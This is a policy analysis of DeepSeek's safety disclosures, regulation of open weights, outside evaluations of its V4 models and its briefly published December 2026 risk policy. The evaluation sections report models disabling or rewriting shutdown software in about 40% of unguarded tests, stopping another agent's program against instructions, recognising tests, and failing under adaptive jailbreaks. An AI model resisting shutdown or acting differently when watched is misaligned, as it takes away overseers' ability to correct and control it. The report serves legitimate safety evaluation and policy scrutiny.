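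The reply is correct, but it answers a different criticism. The assessment goes to the regulator and mainly covers content, while the public learns only that a service has registered. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories as treating safety largely as a matter of compliance, with regulators more concerned about content and information security than about catastrophic misuse. For example, Huawei and Zhejiang University built a "safe" version of R1 to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour, according to *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025).

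There is also some doubt about how strictly companies follow the rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the national standard that sets out the safety requirements, under the title *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. In the introduction, the translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

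Chinese officials have been widening the range of AI risks they consider. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT tested coding models, including DeepSeek's, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a new national working group on AI safety first met on 31 March, and that its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". By September, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks.

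So far this has not led the government to stop open releases. Tech Policy Press infers that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek's V4 an unacceptable risk. Officials may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot check any tests of V4's dangerous capabilities they may have relied on.

### Testing open weights after release

Openness is a better defence, because anyone with enough hardware can test an open model without its developer's permission, remove its refusals and measure what it can do. Testers of a closed model usually have to go through the company's service and its filters, as Arrieta and colleagues did with o3-mini. A reader who distrusts OpenAI's system card cannot download o1 and repeat the tests. Concordia AI, which monitors risks across frontier models through its own platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while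 safety against loss of control had stagnated. It did not need DeepSeek to publish any safety documentation to test DeepSeek's open models.

A developer can test a model while it can still delay the release, but outside testers get the weights when the public does, so their findings come too late to affect that decision. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in late October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, came out on 26 November. If the number in the model's name is its release date, as with R1-0528, the assessment came out 15 weeks after the model.

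If outsiders find a serious problem, DeepSeek can fix its own chatbot, but it cannot recall copies of the weights or even find out who has them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the US economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee's report is hostile to Chinese AI in general, but the difficulty of tracking use would apply to open weights from any country.

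Outside testing also costs money. Arrieta and colleagues could not run the full R1, and few academic groups can afford a proper biological or cyber evaluation. DeepSeek had the model before anyone else, along with the hardware and staff to test it.

### Late and missing documents in the West

Western companies have broken the same norm. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A model card describes a model's design, intended uses and limits, and is shorter than a system card. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

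Two of these companies were weeks late, while DeepSeek was eight months late. GPT-4.1 is the closest parallel to R1 because OpenAI did not plan to publish a system card for it. But OpenAI had already published one for o1, a stronger reasoning model, and it kept GPT-4.1's weights private, so it could still add safeguards or withdraw the model. DeepSeek had not published an earlier card, and it could not withdraw R1 after releasing the weights.

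The documents that Western companies publish have gaps. The Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that Anthropic's latest risk assessment lacked a human uplift trial, an experiment that tests whether a model makes people better at causing harm. By July 2026 the institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line, a level of risk they had said they would not accept. Some now made a pause conditional on what their competitors did. The institute's experts also complained that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release.

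These serious failings weaken any claim that DeepSeek ignored a standard everyone else was keeping, but they don't make the companies' records equal. Critics could show that Anthropic had retreated by comparing the old and new versions of its policy, while DeepSeek had no policy to compare as of June 2026. Mistral scored 0.33, worse than DeepSeek. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one.

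### Demands for disclosure, and whether the new laws cover DeepSeek

The Future of Life Institute asks DeepSeek for a full safety framework, a description of its governance structure and a whistleblower policy. It also wants the company to do safety research voluntarily instead of deferring to the government. CAICT does not ask Chinese signatories for a system card for each model. Under the heading "Know What Is Running", the House Homeland Security Committee instead recommends ways to find out where Americans use Chinese models.

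Europe, California and New York have turned some of these demands into law, though none of the resulting duties applied when DeepSeek released R1.

| Rule | Developers covered | Main disclosure duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU; the strictest duties normally begin above 10²⁵ training operations | Under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
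| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; the fullest duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A published framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports to the state within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A published framework, and incident reports to the state within 72 hours |

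None of them depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer could fall under all three. But R1 almost certainly doesn't meet the size thresholds. Its base model, V3, has 37 billion parameters active at a time, and Stanford CRFM records that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. R1's later reinforcement learning added comparatively little.

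A successor trained with a little over three times as much computing power would cross the European threshold. Crossing California's would take about 30 times as much, and DeepSeek would have to publish a framework there only if its revenue also exceeded $500 million. New York's law has the same revenue test, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

The AI Act exempts open-source models below the European threshold from much of its technical documentation. Their developers must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but nothing on biological or cyber risks. The European Commission can place a smaller model in the stricter category if it judges the model powerful enough. The Act's requirements are mandatory, unlike the Code of Practice, which DeepSeek was not among the first companies to sign.

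The EU is therefore the most likely of the three to force DeepSeek to document a future model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). It could use those powers against DeepSeek's chatbot and paid services in Europe, but not to retrieve weights people have already downloaded.

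## Does DeepSeek now have a safety framework and dangerous-capability results?

DeepSeek now has dangerous-capability results from an outside tester it paid, and they came out in November 2026. It also published a safety framework on 3 December, but the document was gone from its website by the next afternoon.

### What DeepSeek published with V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026 and an updated V4 Pro, numbered 0813, in August. The technical paper on the preview, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more than 50 pages long and has sections on architecture, training, benchmarks and practical tasks such as office work and coding, but none on safety. DeepSeek had shown it could write a safety report seven months before the preview, when it added a ten-page one to the R1 paper.

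V4 Pro was much stronger than R1 and far bigger. DeepSeek's researchers reported that it led other open models on core tasks and trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. By the rule of thumb that put V3 at a third of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, pre-training V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just short of the threshold. Later training may have taken the total over it.

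*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the paper on a smaller successor, lists three hacking benchmarks (SEC-Bench Pro, CyberGym and ExploitGym) among its tests of the model's abilities as an agent. OpenAI had used hacking challenges to set a risk rating for o1, whereas DeepSeek's researchers used theirs to measure ability. The paper's section on training data describes filters for quality and duplication but none for dangerous material, which Moonshot removed from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

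### Fangcun's tests of V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, examined in detail how the new models behave as agents. According to AsiaOne, it ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access, so Fangcun used the same public programming interface (API) as any customer. Fangcun said the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release on 17 October.

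Fangcun tested whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. When the agent was only warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The researchers attributed the behaviour to the model's drive to finish its task, which fits the results well. A developer could apparently prevent most of it with one line of instructions.

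Instructions did not always work, though. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere. Fangcun found that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

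### Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro

Fangcun's work concerned conduct, not what a DeepSeek model could contribute to a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had already tested earlier DeepSeek models for those risks. DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate V4 Pro 0813. The two agreed on the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. It says DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

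That is better than a developer evaluating its own model, as OpenAI mostly did with o1. Concordia AI isn't fully independent, because it advises developers and has reason to stay on good terms with them, but it still published several results unfavorable to DeepSeek.

Concordia AI had black-box access, meaning it could send prompts through an API and read the answers but could not inspect or change the model. It tested the model with and without guardrails and compared it with the April version of V4 Pro, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

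| Risk area | What Concordia AI found about V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit vulnerabilities; cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but is behind the best models tested on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
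| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's; avoids harmful persuasion more often than that version, but less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

DeepSeek had published no dangerous-capability results for R1. Concordia AI placed the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best closed and best open-weight models in all five areas, and named cyberattacks and biology as the main concerns. The biology result is hard to interpret because a model can beat people on a benchmark without enabling a novice to make a pathogen. Only a human uplift trial would directly measure how much the model helps novices.

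Because Concordia AI had only black-box access, it could not retrain the model to stop refusing, as someone with the weights could. It checked its logs for refusals that might have lowered the capability scores, but it may still have underestimated what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

Refusals were weak against adaptive jailbreaks, which an attacker adjusts in response to the model's answers. In Concordia AI's tests, these attacks lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study. DeepSeek's own report on R1 had also shown that the model's safety depended on filters.

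The 40% shutdown figure is uncertain because Concordia AI found that the model very often recognised it was being tested on certain benchmarks, including one for resistance to shutdown. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Fangcun's similar figure of 39% is probably a coincidence, since it tested a different model in a different way. Still, both groups often observed resistance to shutdown, and each found something that greatly reduced it.

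### The policy of 3 December, step by step

On the evening of 3 December, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy in the "transparency centre" of its website. The most detailed account is Cheng's (2026) Chinese news article, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. According to its title, DeepSeek will not open-source every model.

DeepSeek begins by testing a model for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) sets out what each covers. The chemical and biological risk is that the model makes any stage of a weapon easier, from design to use. Manipulation covers persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few whose decisions have major consequences. Loss of control means that a system's goals drift and it eventually escapes human control. The four risks closely match those in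 the EU's Code of Practice, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators partly in mind.

In each area, the testers establish what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) draws the distinction between ability and tendency from the policy, explaining that a model that can deceive people may have no inclination to do so.

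ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model needs separate approval for release as open weights and for use on the company's own website and API. The approvals are separate because only the hosted service has guardrails. DeepSeek also committed to testing every model without those guardrails before releasing its weights.

DeepSeek then assigns tiers by risk area rather than by overall benchmark rank, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with middling general scores could therefore still be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

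| Tier | Where the model stands in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before opening the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Carry out a red-line analysis; apply strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; test without guardrails; consider a staged release; get the ethics committee's explicit approval |
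| L3 | Level with or above the frontier reference models | Show through a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by a margin recorded internally; get the committee's approval |

The red lines come from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published. According to Guancha, DeepSeek uses five of them to cover the four areas. The red lines define a danger by the setting in which the model operates, the source of the threat and the capabilities that make the harm possible. Concordia AI has therefore helped to supply both the standard and the most important evidence about whether a DeepSeek model meets it.

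DeepSeek's staff must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, say how uncertain they are, and record how much the model adds to the existing risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. Ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the options as pausing the release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous capability. These options all concern release, whereas the Seoul Commitments also cover halting development. Liu notes that Anthropic had just postponed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

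A new ethics committee oversees all this. Its members, at least seven including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts, but the people who build and sell the models sit on the committee that approves them. As a safeguard, ChinaTechNews reports, the teams that run safety evaluations must be kept separate from those that manage releases.

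DeepSeek's most direct answer to the criticism of R1 is its promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report where appropriate. These documents would include most of what a system card contains. Besides giving the usual technical details, DeepSeek would confirm that it had evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including those of outside testers) and give its reasons for releasing the model.

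DeepSeek's plans for after release are less extensive. It would monitor public reports and research, take complaints through a contact channel, and rely on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the harms in the policy. Licence terms are a weak safeguard here because DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

### Which tier would V4 Pro fall into?

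Concordia AI placed V4 Pro 0813 below the strongest open-weight model in every area it tested, which would suggest L1 in each under DeepSeek's rules. DeepSeek could then release the weights after an ordinary assessment, without red-line analysis or committee approval, even though the unguarded model often rewrote shutdown scripts and its safety scores collapsed under attack.

This is an inference, and DeepSeek might reach a different conclusion. It chooses its own reference models, and its researchers had described the April preview as the best open model on core tasks. If DeepSeek also ranked V4 Pro first among open models in one of the four risk areas, the model would move up to L2 in that area. DeepSeek could also find the risk unacceptable in an ordinary L1 assessment and stop the release.

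A more general problem is that the tiers' thresholds rise as rivals improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model solves 50 out of 100 hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 80. A DeepSeek model that solves 60 falls into L2 and needs the committee's approval. A year later, a rival releases an open-weight model that solves 70. The same DeepSeek model now falls into L1, although it is as useful to a hacker as before.

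There is a reasonable argument for this approach. If anyone can already download a model that solves 70 tasks, one that solves 60 gives attackers little they didn't have. But if every developer reasons this way, each record-setting release makes it easier to justify releasing less capable models after it. DeepSeek's own releases would also make its later models easier to justify. The red lines should limit this, but DeepSeek has to apply them only from L2 upwards. An L1 model could therefore be over a red line if another developer's open model had already crossed it.

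When OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to o1, it used fixed risk levels that did not depend on what rival models could do. o1 was rated medium risk for the help it could give experts with a known biological threat, and it would have received the same rating even if competitors' models had offered the same help. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed a release. Companies can change such levels, however, and some Western developers have since made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do.

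### Reactions and the internal safety margin

The first public reaction was mostly about openness. Guancha reports that many developers feared DeepSeek was preparing to stop releasing weights. It called the fear exaggerated, since DeepSeek began the document by restating its commitment to open weights.

The more serious objection concerns the safety margin for L3 models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes a traceable written record that stays inside the company. An unsigned ChinaTechNews article, which wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing, points out that the company did not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin and relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits. Cheng also wonders how anyone will quantify the margin.

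This objection is largely right. The model card would give DeepSeek's conclusions and reasons, but the margin determines whether people can download the most dangerous models, and readers would have to trust DeepSeek's account of it. Western developers also withhold sensitive details, and nobody should expect a company to publish its full findings on pathogens. DeepSeek could give the complete analysis to an outside evaluator and publish that evaluator's verdict, much as it did with Concordia AI's tests.

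Liu and Guancha both asked what will happen when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has built its reputation on strong open models, so holding back its best one would hurt its business. The policy is voluntary, and only people at DeepSeek can enforce it.

### The missing document

On 4 December, Guancha noticed that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and published screenshots of the transparency centre from that day and the day before. Users' saved copies were still circulating on social media. On 6 December, ChinaTechNews described the policy as current and did not mention the removal. By that date, no explanation, replacement or restored copy had appeared.

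DeepSeek may have taken the document down to correct it, because it had published too early, or to calm developers worried about open weights. It may still be following the policy internally, but nobody outside can hold the company to it with much confidence. The next major release will give some indication of whether it is, because the policy requires the model card to confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model for all four risks and to give the results.
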